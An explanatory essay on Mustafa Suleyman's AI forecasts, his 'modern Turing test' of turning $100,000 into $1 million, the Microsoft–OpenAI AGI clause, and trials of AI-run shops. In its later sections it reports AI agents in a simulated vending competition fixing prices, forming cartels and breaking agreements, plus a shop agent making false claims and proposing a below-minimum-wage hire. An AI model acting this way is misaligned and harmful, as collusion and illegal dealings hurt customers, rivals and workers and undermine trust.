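# Mustafa Suleyman's AI forecasts, from artificial capable intelligence to humanist superintelligence

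## Who Suleyman is and what he has forecast

Mustafa Suleyman is a British entrepreneur who co-founded the artificial intelligence companies DeepMind and Inflection AI. He has run Microsoft's AI division, Microsoft AI, since March 2024. Since 2023 he has repeatedly forecast in public how soon AI will be able to run a business, match people at most tasks and take over most office work. Since November 2025 he has also argued for a kind of very powerful AI that he calls humanist superintelligence.

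Suleyman builds and sells the technology he makes forecasts about. For part of this period, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also limited what he could build, and the limit depended on a term he uses in his forecasts. An explanation of his vocabulary therefore comes first, followed by his jobs and the contract, and then the forecasts.

### The vocabulary

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of machine intelligence in a 1950 article, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". In the usual version, a human judge converses with an unseen partner, and a machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell whether it is a person or a machine (WinBuzzer, 2023). Suleyman thinks little of this as a milestone. He told Bloomberg in June 2023 that passing the test shows nothing about what a system can do or understand (Fortune, 2023). In *Towards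 Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) wrote that the test had been "effectively passed" with hardly anyone noticing.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that is about as good as most people at most tasks, but people disagree on the details. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, describe a system as capable as an individual human at most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's public definition, as Fortune (2025) paraphrased it, is limited to most cognitive tasks of economic value. Suleyman wrote in November 2025 that people often take AGI to mean matching human performance at *all* tasks, which is a much higher bar. His own usage has shifted over the years, so the dates he forecasts mean little unless we know which definition he was using at the time.

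Superintelligence is AI that goes far beyond human performance. Goldman and Kahn pointed out in 2025 that no such system existed and that scientists disagreed about whether current methods could ever produce one. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in the world at a given time. Companies that say they are pursuing superintelligence spend most of their effort training frontier models, hoping each will get them closer.

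An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a payment service. For example, a system that finds a supplier, places the order and pays the invoice is acting as an agent, but a chatbot that only recommends a supplier isn't.

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour fit human interests. Suleyman also often talks about containment, which means limiting what a system can do, whatever its aims. A company worried about its AI emptying the corporate bank account could contain the AI by withholding the password, whereas an aligned AI would leave the money alone even with full access. Suleyman has long wanted strict limits to come before any reliance on good behaviour, according to TechRadar's *An unreleased AI tackled a 150-year-old math problem*, published in late 2026, when he was still chief executive of Microsoft AI.

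### From DeepMind to Microsoft

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. The lab made headlines in 2016 when its AlphaGo program beat a champion at the board game Go. Suleyman worked on applied AI. According to his official biography at Inflection AI, his teams put AI systems to use in health, energy and Google's own products.

In August 2019, *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (Turner and Bergen, 2019) reported that Suleyman was on leave from DeepMind after controversy over some of the projects he had led. Tech Brew (2021), drawing on an investigation by Insider, later gave a different explanation, reporting that employees had complained for years of bullying and public humiliation, and that at least two incidents had reportedly led to confidential settlements of more than $150,000 each. In December 2019 he moved to Google itself as a vice-president,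 responsible for AI policy and, according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Exits Google for VC Firm Greylock*, AI product management.

In 2022 Suleyman left Google for the venture capital firm Greylock Partners. That same year he co-founded Inflection AI and became its chief executive. CRN's *Microsoft Hires Multiple Inflection AI Leaders* lists Microsoft, which later hired him, and its co-founder Bill Gates among the investors in Inflection's $1.3 billion funding round of 2023.

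Suleyman was running Inflection when his book *The Coming Wave* came out in September 2023. One of its ideas was a new kind of Turing test, in which an AI has to make money. Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* (2023) noted that several news outlets had picked up the idea in June, about ten weeks before the book came out.

Suleyman's move to Microsoft came on 19 March 2024. In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (2024), Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told staff that Suleyman would be executive vice-president and chief executive of a new organisation, Microsoft AI. It took in the teams behind Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser. Karén Simonyan, Inflection's chief scientist, who had led work on DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero, became chief scientist of Microsoft AI.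 Nadella wrote that "several members" of the Inflection team were coming too, but Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was hiring most of Inflection's staff. Engadget's *Microsoft hires DeepMind cofounder to lead its new consumer AI division* (2024) noted the discrepancy at the time.

The job covered consumer products and the research behind them. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, kept overall AI strategy and partnerships, and Nadella wrote that Microsoft would keep building its products on OpenAI's models. The memo gave no reason to think that Suleyman had come to build AGI, which Microsoft had no right to attempt at the time.

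### What the contract with OpenAI allowed

Microsoft and OpenAI have been partners since 2019. Broadly, OpenAI did the research and supplied the models, while Microsoft built and sold products based on them. Microsoft got exclusive rights to use OpenAI's technology in return for its investment and data centres. Goldman and Kahn report that the contract also barred Microsoft from pursuing its own AGI research and capped the computing power it could use for any one model. Suleyman described this to them as "a big limitation" for a company as large as Microsoft.

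The bar's end date is less certain. Business Insider, as excerpted by the news aggregator Briefly, gave it as 2030, citing a person familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* had given the same date earlier. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI seems to have confirmed it publicly. Microsoft could still build smaller systems in the meantime, and Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* mentions small language models and systems for images and voice.

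Microsoft's exclusive rights under the contract also ran only until AGI arrived, and OpenAI alone could decide when that was. This gave OpenAI leverage, since declaring AGI could end or change what Microsoft was entitled to. Fortune reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would prematurely declare some high-performing model to be AGI. So when a Microsoft executive talked about the date of AGI in those years, a great deal of money depended on it.

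The two companies signed a new agreement in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced the terms on 28 October, and these are the ones that bear on Suleyman's work:

- Microsoft may pursue AGI, alone or with other partners.
- If OpenAI declares AGI, an independent panel of experts has to verify the claim.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032 and cover models that come after AGI.
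- Its rights to OpenAI's research methods end sooner, either in 2030 or when the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first.
- If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone has declared it, a cap on computing power still applies, though one far above what the leading models of 2025 needed.

So Microsoft gained the freedom to compete and kept its access to OpenAI's models. In exchange, it gave up its right of first refusal to provide OpenAI's computing power.

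AGI stayed in the contract for another six months. On 27 February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for establishing it were unchanged (Willison, 2026). They then amended the deal again, and Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that its licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Under these terms, reaching AGI no longer changes what the companies owe each other, and The Decoder reported that the AGI clause was gone.

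### From Copilot to frontier models

On 6 November 2025, nine days after Microsoft published the terms of the October agreement, Suleyman announced a new group within Microsoft AI called the MAI Superintelligence Team. He would lead it, with Simonyan as chief scientist. He told Axios that it would be "a good year or two" before the team was producing frontier models.

In June 2026, Suleyman told the Verge's podcast Decoder, in *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, that Microsoft had decided in early 2025, before the announcement, to invest in its own frontier models, and that this decision shaped the contract talks. He argued that if superintelligence was going to be the most valuable technology of all time, Microsoft couldn't rely on another company for it forever. He made much the same case to the Financial Times in February 2026, when he spoke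 of "true self-sufficiency" and of models trained with gigawatts of computing capacity, according to OODA Loop's summary, *Mustafa Suleyman plots AI ‘self-sufficiency’ as Microsoft loosens OpenAI ties*.

For about four months, Suleyman ran both the consumer products and the superintelligence team. On 17 March 2026, he and Nadella told staff in *Announcing Copilot leadership update* that Microsoft would merge the consumer and commercial versions of Copilot under Jacob Andreou, Suleyman's head of product and growth, who would now report to Nadella. Suleyman kept a seat on the Copilot leadership team and an informal line to Andreou, but his main job became building models for Microsoft over the next five years. The memos present this as a long-planned step. Reuters' *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* (2026) also attributes it to Microsoft's rush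 to improve Copilot and get more people to use it.

Suleyman's accounts of when superintelligence became his plan at Microsoft don't quite match. In the March 2026 memo he wrote that he "came to Microsoft with an overriding mission: to create Superintelligence". Three months later, Decoder's host asked him whether the new arrangement had been the plan when Microsoft hired him. He answered that it had certainly been the plan for the last 18 months, which goes back only to about the end of 2024. He may have had the ambition from the start and the company may have accepted it later, but his official job in 2024 was Copilot, Bing and Edge.

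Microsoft continues to depend on OpenAI. Suleyman told Decoder in the same interview that OpenAI still made the best models in the world and that they powered most of what Microsoft did, even though his team had just released several models of its own.

### The four claims

Suleyman made the first of his main claims while he was at Inflection AI and the other three at Microsoft.

1. In 2023, as chief executive of Inflection AI, he proposed a "modern Turing test", in which an AI receives $100,000 and must legally turn it into $1 million, and he forecast that AI would pass it within a few years.
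2. In December 2024, as head of Microsoft's consumer AI products and with the bar on AGI research still in force, he said that AGI was plausible within two to five hardware generations, counting each major release of AI chips as one generation of 18 to 24 months.
3. In February 2026, while he was in charge of both Copilot and the superintelligence team, he told the Financial Times that AI would automate most of the tasks of professionals who work at a computer within 12 to 18 months.
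4. In November 2025, as leader of the new superintelligence team and still in charge of Copilot, he proposed humanist superintelligence, meaning very capable AI that tends towards specific domains, has limited autonomy and stays under human control.

Suleyman has already revised his claim about professional work. By June 2026, he was saying that AI would take over mundane tasks and denying that it would replace white-collar jobs in the next 18 months. Okemwa (2026) reported this in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*, under a headline that called it backtracking.

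Humanist superintelligence is a proposal about what to build, so it has no deadline. But it rests on the assumption, which Suleyman shares, that somebody will be able to build superintelligence fairly soon. He told Decoder that superintelligence was "just around the corner".

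## The modern Turing test: what it asks and what a pass would show

Suleyman set out his modern Turing test in 2023, in *The Coming Wave* and in a column for MIT Technology Review. To pass, an AI given $100,000 would have to carry out a single instruction: "make $1 million on a retail web platform" within a few months. ACS's *A new Turing test should see if AI can make money* quotes this from the column. The book's instruction is nearly the same but names Amazon as the platform, according to Bayesian Investor's 2023 review, also titled *The Coming Wave*.

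### The work behind the instruction

To carry out the instruction, the AI would have to set up and run an online shop. It would research what people want to buy, then design a product. In Bloomberg's account, which Language Log quotes, the AI draws up blueprints, finds a manufacturer on a site like Alibaba (where factories sell to businesses) and writes the listing for Amazon or Walmart.com. In his column, Suleyman also lists dealing with logistics hubs, negotiating contracts, and creating and running marketing campaigns.

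Many of these steps are easy to do badly, and a mistake in one uses up money that the later ones need. Say the AI designs a lunch box and orders 10,000 at $5 each, spending half its money before anyone has bought one. If the lids leak, it has to notice this from the reviews, get the factory to fix the fault, and pay for the returns out of what is left.

Chatbots could already help with writing in 2023. Suleyman wanted more than "outlining a strategy and drafting some copy", which is roughly what GPT-4 managed that March when the writer Jackson Fall gave it $100 and told it to be an entrepreneur. According to ACS, Suleyman thought an AI would need a memory, up-to-date information about the business, and "hierarchical planning", in which it breaks a goal into subgoals and moves between the two.

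Suleyman left a few steps to humans. *The first million is always the hardest*, from the circuit-board maker AT&S, mentions that a person would have to open the bank account, and Today in the Markets adds signing legal documents. These exceptions seem reasonable because banks and courts deal with people and companies, so an AI's failure to open an account would reflect banking rules much more than the AI's abilities.

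### Why Suleyman wanted a target short of AGI

The test is supposed to detect artificial capable intelligence (ACI), which Suleyman defined in the book as "the point at which AI can achieve complex goals and tasks with minimal oversight". P2P Foundation's *Artificial Capable Intelligence* reproduces the passage. He placed ACI between the AI of 2023 and any runaway superintelligence.

Turing's test, which Suleyman thought rewarded talk, was one of two targets he wanted to replace. He complained that it revealed nothing about whether a system could plan "over abstract time horizons", according to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023).

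*The Coming Wave*, which Suleyman wrote with the publisher and writer Michael Bhaskar, argued that public debate had split between the AI already on people's phones and a speculative AGI due at "some hazy point in the future". They thought this left out the systems likely to matter soonest, which would pursue goals without being conscious or matching people at everything. Their examples range from organising a retirement party to planning and running a hospital or an invasion.

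Suleyman also made an economic argument. For a vast range of business tasks, he wrote, "all you need is access to a computer", and most of the world's economic output passes through screens at some point. So an AI that could use a screen well enough to run a shop might be able to do most of what a company does, with a small team of managers checking its work. This is plausible for online retail, which is probably why he chose it. Extending the argument to a hospital is a much bigger step, because a lot of the work there happens away from screens.

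It's less clear whether Suleyman saw ACI as something to aim for or to watch out for. He told TIME in 2023 that he hoped to reach it before AGI, and that AI development would need some kind of pause before labs went too far towards AGI. But Bhaskar and Suleyman also called the test "a warning that we're in a new phase for AI". That warning would come rather late, because an AI that could repeatedly turn $100,000 into $300,000 on its own would fail the test but still be a very big change for anyone who runs a small business.

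Suleyman introduced the term ACI to distinguish it from AGI. A 2023 Google DeepMind paper nevertheless listed ACI among the existing frameworks for defining AGI, according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* By January 2026, Suleyman was describing ACI as a milestone on the way to AGI.

### What the wording leaves open

Suleyman has restated the test several times, usually with fewer conditions. On the Moonshots Podcast in December 2025 (*moonshots ep216 mustafa suleyman agi race transcript*), he asked which model would be the first to turn $100,000 into $1 million, and he agreed when an interviewer summed this up as an agent making a tenfold return on investment. He then wrote on X, "Can an agent take $100k and legally turn it into $1M?" TelecomLive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a 'test' for Sam Altman* quotes the post, and Agarwal's *Can AI take $100,000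 & legally turn it into $1 million* reported it on 6 January 2026.

| Version | Where the AI makes the money | Time limit | Human help | Must it be legal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column, 2023 | A retail web platform | A few months | Minimal oversight | Not stated |
| Bhaskar and Suleyman's summary of the book | The internet | None | None ("on its own") | Not stated |
| Podcast, December 2025 | Anywhere | None | Not stated | Not stated |
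| Post on X, January 2026 | Anywhere | None | Not stated | Yes |

"Make $1 million" could mean $1 million in revenue or in profit. The revenue target would be easy to meet, since an AI could buy $100,000 of goods, sell them at cost, and do this ten times without making a profit. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* took it to mean $1 million in profit, which would leave the AI with $1.1 million. The 2026 wording, turning $100,000 into $1 million, is clearer because it most naturally means ending up with $1 million, a gain of $900,000.

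The time limit of "a few months" makes the test very hard. The AI commentator Nina Schick set a six-month limit in her own version, according to Analytics India Magazine. To multiply its money by ten in that time, an AI would have to grow it by about 47% a month. With no deadline, the task is trivial. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *DeepMind Co-Founder Proposes a New Kind of Turing Test For Chatbots* pointed out that bank interest would eventually be enough. At 4% a year, it would take about 59 years.

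In the book, Suleyman distinguished an AI that needs "a few minor human interventions" from one that works fully autonomously, and he expected them at different dates. He didn't say what makes an intervention minor. If a person steps in once, for five minutes, to stop the AI from ordering 10,000 leaking lunch boxes, the intervention is brief but may have saved the business.

**Attempts.** None of the versions limits how many times an AI may try, or obliges anyone to report the failures.

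**Which businesses count.** The 2023 column requires a retail platform, but the 2026 post seems to allow trading shares, gambling or promoting a cryptocurrency. In Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, Peter Diamandis, who hosts the Moonshots podcast, claimed that AI was already passing the test. His evidence was Truth Terminal, an AI agent that posted on X. By his account, the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin, it promoted a meme coin (a cryptocurrency whose value rests mostly on its popularity), and its holdings rose to more than $1 million. Even if all of this is accurate, Truth Terminal would fail the 2023 test because it didn't design a product, deal with a factory or sell anything to a shopper, though it might well pass the 2026 version.

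**Legality.** Suleyman presumably never meant fraud to count, but he only added "legally" in 2026. The word matters because cheating is often the quickest way to a tenfold return. An AI could, for example, sell counterfeits or take orders for goods it never ships. The requirement also makes the test usefully harder, since the AI now has to comply with tax, product safety and consumer law. It still allows businesses that are lawful but bad for people. AT&S suggested also requiring the product to be sustainable, so that an AI couldn't pass by selling more pointless products.

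### How far luck could carry an AI

Suppose an AI has no talent for business, so that over many runs it ends up, on average, with the $100,000 it started with. Suppose also that it can't borrow, so it can't finish below zero. How often could it still reach $1 million?

Call the probability *p*. The successful runs alone add at least *p* × $1 million to the average final balance, and the other runs can't subtract anything from it. Since the average is $100,000, *p* can't be more than 10%. This is an application of Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability theory, which in this case comes to:

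*chance of finishing with at least $1 million ≤ average final balance ÷ $1 million*

An AI needs no skill to reach that 10% ceiling. A few lines of code could stake everything on a fair bet that pays $1 million one time in ten and nothing otherwise.

One pass proves little, especially if we don't know how many attempts there were. If twenty teams each ran an AI with a 10% chance of passing, the probability that at least one would pass is about 88%. Any team that passed would announce its result, and the others would probably keep quiet.

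Repeated runs are much more informative. If the same AI makes five independent attempts with a 10% chance each time, the probability of three or more passes is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. Someone who saw three passes in five could be fairly confident that the AI makes money on average.

They could be less confident about how much it makes. An AI with an expected gain has a higher average final balance, and the ceiling rises in proportion:

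| Average final balance | Highest possible chance of passing one run | At least one pass in five | Three or more passes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% | 41% | 0.9% |
| $120,000 | 12% | 47% | 1.4% |
| $150,000 | 15% | 56% | 2.7% |
| $200,000 | 20% | 67% | 5.8% |
| $500,000 | 50% | 97% | 50% |

The gain could come from luck rather than the AI's skill. If lunch boxes happen to be in fashion that year, everyone selling them has a higher expected profit. The five runs also wouldn't be independent, because the same fashion would help all of them.

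Debt also raises the ceiling, because it gives the AI more to gamble with. Online sellers can sometimes get stock from a supplier before paying for it. An AI that breaks even on average but can finish as much as $100,000 in debt has a ceiling of about 18%.

If all that matters is reaching $1 million, an AI with a modestly successful business does better to gamble its money than to keep running the business. An AI that reliably turned $100,000 into $300,000 would fail every time, while one that bet the entire $100,000 would pass up to one time in ten. A fairer test would judge the AI by its average result over many runs and by the records of what it did.

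### Is profit a good thing to measure?

Most people would fail the test. Hackaday's *The Turing Test Is Dead Long Live the Turing Test* (2023) remarked that most of us aren't intelligent by this standard, and the linguist writing at Language Log pointed out that many capable people would be bad at the game or wouldn't want to play it. This is true, but it only makes failing weak evidence that an AI isn't intelligent. Repeated passes could still be good evidence that it is. The objection is more serious if researchers use the test to track progress, since an AI could get steadily better at business for years and still fail every time.

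To judge how impressive a pass is, we would also need to know how often experienced Amazon sellers succeed with the same money, which the test doesn't measure. The AI researcher Andrew Ng included a comparison like this in the alternative he proposed in 2026, in *How to test for artificial general intelligence*. In his version, a computer gets the sort of task a remote worker might do, and it passes if it does the task as well as a skilled human.

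Hackaday also suggested that a spreadsheet script that studied the performance of mutual funds could do the same, given enough time. The script would fail the test as worded in 2023, because a mutual fund isn't a product on a retail platform and, at 7% a year, the money would take about 34 years to grow tenfold. It would pass under the 2026 wording, because Suleyman had dropped both of the conditions that excluded it. If a trading program did pass, most of the credit would arguably belong to its designer, which was Language Log's first worry on reading a headline about the proposal.

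The most common complaint in 2023 was that making money is a poor measure of intelligence. Gizmodo said that only the "wealth-obsessed realm of big tech" could have come up with the idea. Suleyman's answer in the column was that he wanted to know what the machine could do, not "whether the machine is intelligent as such". On the podcast in 2025, he called the test "a pretty good measure of performance and capability", on the grounds that we measure the economy in dollars and cents.

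I think this answer is half right.

It deals with the complaint about intelligence, although Suleyman invited that complaint by faulting Turing's test for missing something "key to human intelligence" and then offering a replacement that doesn't measure intelligence either. But profit is a noisy measure of capability too. A commenter at Language Log gave the example of gag gifts, where almost everything fails and the occasional hit makes a fortune. Profit also depends on the competition. The first AI to run a shop well would compete with human sellers, but the thousandth, with the same abilities, might fail because it would compete with 999 similar AIs.

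Another commenter there, Kenny Easwaran, defended the test by arguing that anything that can *reliably* turn $100,000 into $1 million will quickly amass a lot of wealth and power, so we should want to know about it whether or not we call it intelligent. His argument seems correct, but it depends on the word "reliably", which isn't in any of Suleyman's versions of the test.

Even a reliable pass would show ability in only one line of work. Bhaskar and Suleyman wrote that ACIs would achieve "a wide range" of goals, but also that an AI that makes the million is an ACI. Language Log's author suspected that people in other fields would choose tests from their own work, such as managing a lawsuit or running and publishing a psychology experiment. The "Economic Turing Test" proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, handles this better. As *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes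 it, an AI does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer hires it. Mann would call AI transformative once it could pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Neither a lucky product nor an AI that was good only at running shops could reach that threshold.

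## When the test was to be passed, and how AI-run businesses have done

Suleyman has given at least three dates for when an AI could pass his test. One of those dates has gone by, and the other two are still to come.

| When he said it | What he expected | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Within two years, AI creates and sells products on its own | Mid-2025 |
| January 2024 | Within five years, AI that can make, market and sell a product is cheap and widely available | January 2029, or the end of 2029 at the latest |
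| December 2025 | Within two years, an agent turns $100,000 into $1 million | December 2027 |

The first date comes from The Decoder, which took it from the forthcoming book. Fortune and Business Insider (2023) both covered the proposal on 20 June 2023, so the two years ended around June 2025. Counting from the book's publication instead only moves the deadline to September 2025. The forecast, as The Decoder paraphrased it, is also easier to meet than the test, because an AI could create and sell products without multiplying its money by ten.

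Suleyman gave the second date on a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 18 January 2024. *Mustafa Suleyman's AI predictions* (Loosley, 2024) relays a press report of his remarks. Asked how long AI would need to pass an exam like the Turing test, Suleyman answered with his own version, in which an AI acts as entrepreneur, project manager and inventor. He was "pretty sure" AI would do this "within the next five years, certainly before the end of the decade", and added that the capabilities would be "widely available for very cheap, potentially even in open source".

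The two forecasts are compatible, although the deadline seems to have slipped from 2025 to 2029 in about seven months. The Davos forecast is about when the ability will be cheap and common, which usually happens some years after a technology first works. It also includes no sum of money, so any profit would count, and it could come true even if no AI ever made the million.

The third date is less secure. *Mustafa Suleyman: A Decade on the Flat Exponential*, a third party's summary of the Moonshots interview, reports that he expected a pass "within 2 years (by 2027)". This is a paraphrase, and he may have been vaguer. Two years from the interview is December 2027, but "by 2027" could also mean before the year starts. According to the summary, he expected AI to take longer with science than with business, because business tasks offer more training data and more chances to keep a human involved.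 The second reason doesn't fit this test well, since the test is supposed to show what an AI can do with hardly any human help.

### A fridge in San Francisco

When the first deadline arrived, some of the best public evidence on how well AI can run a shop came from Anthropic's Project Vend. In June 2025 Anthropic published the results of the project's first phase, in which its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop at the company's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some stackable baskets and an iPad for payments. The trial lasted a month, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety and has run most of the public trials of this kind.

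The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, played the wholesaler. Its email tool couldn't send real emails. Claudius didn't have to design a product or deal with a factory, so its job was much easier than the one Suleyman had described.

Claudius still lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could take the same drink for free. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. The worst losses came from metal cubes. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others joined in, and Claudius quoted prices without finding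 out what the cubes cost.

Claudius also didn't reliably learn. An employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". Claudius agreed the point was excellent and announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. A business that has to grow tenfold in a few months must use its first sales to correct its plans.

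On the night of 31 March 2025, Claudius claimed to have visited the Simpsons' home address to sign a contract. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic couldn't explain what had triggered this.

The trial was unfairly hard in one respect. The customers worked at an AI company and tried to trick the agent from the start, whereas most Amazon shoppers don't try to talk sellers into giving products away. Anthropic thought that better tools and instructions would fix many of the failures, and the second phase tested this.

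### Fewer losses, and a lot of supervision

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported on the second phase in December. Claudius had moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could see what each item had cost, keep records on customers, and check prices with a web browser. The business had expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks had mostly disappeared.

Anthropic's most useful change was to make Claudius follow a procedure of looking up costs and delivery times before quoting them. Prices rose and customers waited longer, but the quotes were now realistic.

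Giving Claudius a boss helped less. Anthropic set up a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each refund or credit gave up all the revenue from a sale. When Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Cash approved about eight times as often as it refused. Cash also got its sums wrong, in one message giving the gap between revenue of $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000 as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too small. Anthropic suspected that the shop made money despite its chief executive, and noted that Cash and Claudius were the same underlying model with the same weaknesses.

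A third agent, Clothius, came closest to the part of Suleyman's test where the AI develops a product. It designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and stress balls, and many sold at a decent profit. But it worked from customers' specifications, whereas in Suleyman's test the AI has to work out what strangers want.

People were involved throughout. Claudius had no way to pay for anything, so a human checked every purchase. Staff delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and helped the agents out of awkward situations. When an engineer proposed agreeing a price in advance for onions to be bought in January, Claudius and Cash were both ready to sign, until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Suleyman's 2026 wording requires the money to be made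 legally, and in both cases a person recognised the legal problem.

It's also hard to say how profitable the second phase was, because Anthropic gives no sign that its profit figures include the cost of running the models or the time of the staff who helped. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines at AI companies and similar firms. Agents could ask Andon Labs for help with ordering or restocking, and it might charge them a fee. This is sensible because at least some of the human work then shows up as a cost.

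Anthropic also let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the system in their newsroom. Futurism reported that the agent there started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The agent ended up broke, and according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters had talked it into giving away its entire stock.

### Tenfold gains in a simulation

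Agents do far better when the business is simulated. Before trying real machines, Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, in which the agent runs the business for a simulated year. It orders stock, haggles with suppliers, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries go missing, and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

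Models have failed at this in different ways. In late 2025, some stopped looking for a good supplier and accepted a high price, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept searching or negotiating until it got a reasonable one. Andon Labs suspected that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did badly because it trusted people too much. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 later beat Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reported on a version of Vending-Bench in which three models competed on the same San Francisco street. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average final balance of $11,182, about 22 times the $500 that Vending-Bench agents start with.

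That is more than twice the multiple Suleyman asks for, but it's much easier to reach from $500 than from $100,000, because one vending machine can sell only so much in a year, however much money its owner starts with. To gain $900,000 at Opus 5's rate, an agent would need to run about 84 machines for a whole year. The simulation provides the machine, but a real owner would have to buy it, find somewhere to put it and pay someone to fill it. At $3,000 each, 84 machines would cost $252,000 up front, more than twice the $100,000 budget.

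The suppliers and customers are also simulated, and there are no courts. This matters because the agents, who could email each other under pseudonyms, started coordinating prices once they learned they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for the third model, Kimi K3. Opus 5 also tried to become a wholesaler and used discounts to pressure its rivals. Distill Intelligence adds that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs but still underperformed.

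Price-fixing between competitors is a crime in the United States. An agent that made its million this way would fail the 2026 version of the test. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said it was unclear whether the models recognised that they were in an experiment, so we don't know whether they would do the same in a real market.

The best scores also leave plenty of room for improvement. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the standard simulation. Opus 5's balance is less than a fifth of that, though the comparison is a little unfair because Opus 5 had two competitors on the same street.

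### A real shop with $100,000

Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026, is probably the closest public trial to the one Suleyman proposed, and it started with the same amount of money. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Petersson and his co-founder Axel Backlund signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, then gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card and told it to run the shop.

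Luna had more to do than Claudius. It found decorators on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone and paid them, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg's. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna also chose the stock, advertised jobs and held about 20 video interviews with its camera off. Luna dealt with real suppliers and real contracts, which neither Vending-Bench nor the first phase of Project Vend had.

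KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna expected to turn a profit in three months, which the founders correctly thought unlikely. Early on, bzh.life reported losses of about $13,000 and Luna's estimate that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. By mid-September, after about five months, the shop had just over $60,000 of its budget left and had earned around $20,000 in revenue, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). That is roughly $130 a day, about a quarter of Luna's break-even estimate.

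The real loss is probably bigger than the $40,000 missing from the budget. If the balance fell by $40,000 while $20,000 came in, then about $60,000 went out. But the costs that outsiders can estimate already add up to more than that:

| Cost over five months | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rent, at $7,500 a month | $37,500 |
| Running the AI, as etailment reported it | About $20,000 |
| One clerk for 40 hours a week, at $22 an hour | About $19,000 |
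| Total, before stock and decorating | About $76,500 |

Unless the landlord waived some months' rent, Andon Labs must be paying some of these bills from outside the $100,000. With $20,000 of revenue, the shop would have lost at least $56,000, before counting the cost of stock such as candles.

Luna kept ordering candles in every size and scent, an employee said in a New York Times report relayed by Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026). It also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet seat covers for the staff toilet but put them on sale in the shop instead. Mistakes in the staff rota closed the shop for several days. etailment found that Luna priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48, when it normally sells for $25. An SFGate reporter, quoted by Slashdot, was the only customer there on a sunny weekday afternoon. He had to order his drink from Luna by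 phone, and when he asked for an Olipop, which is a soda, Luna told him that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

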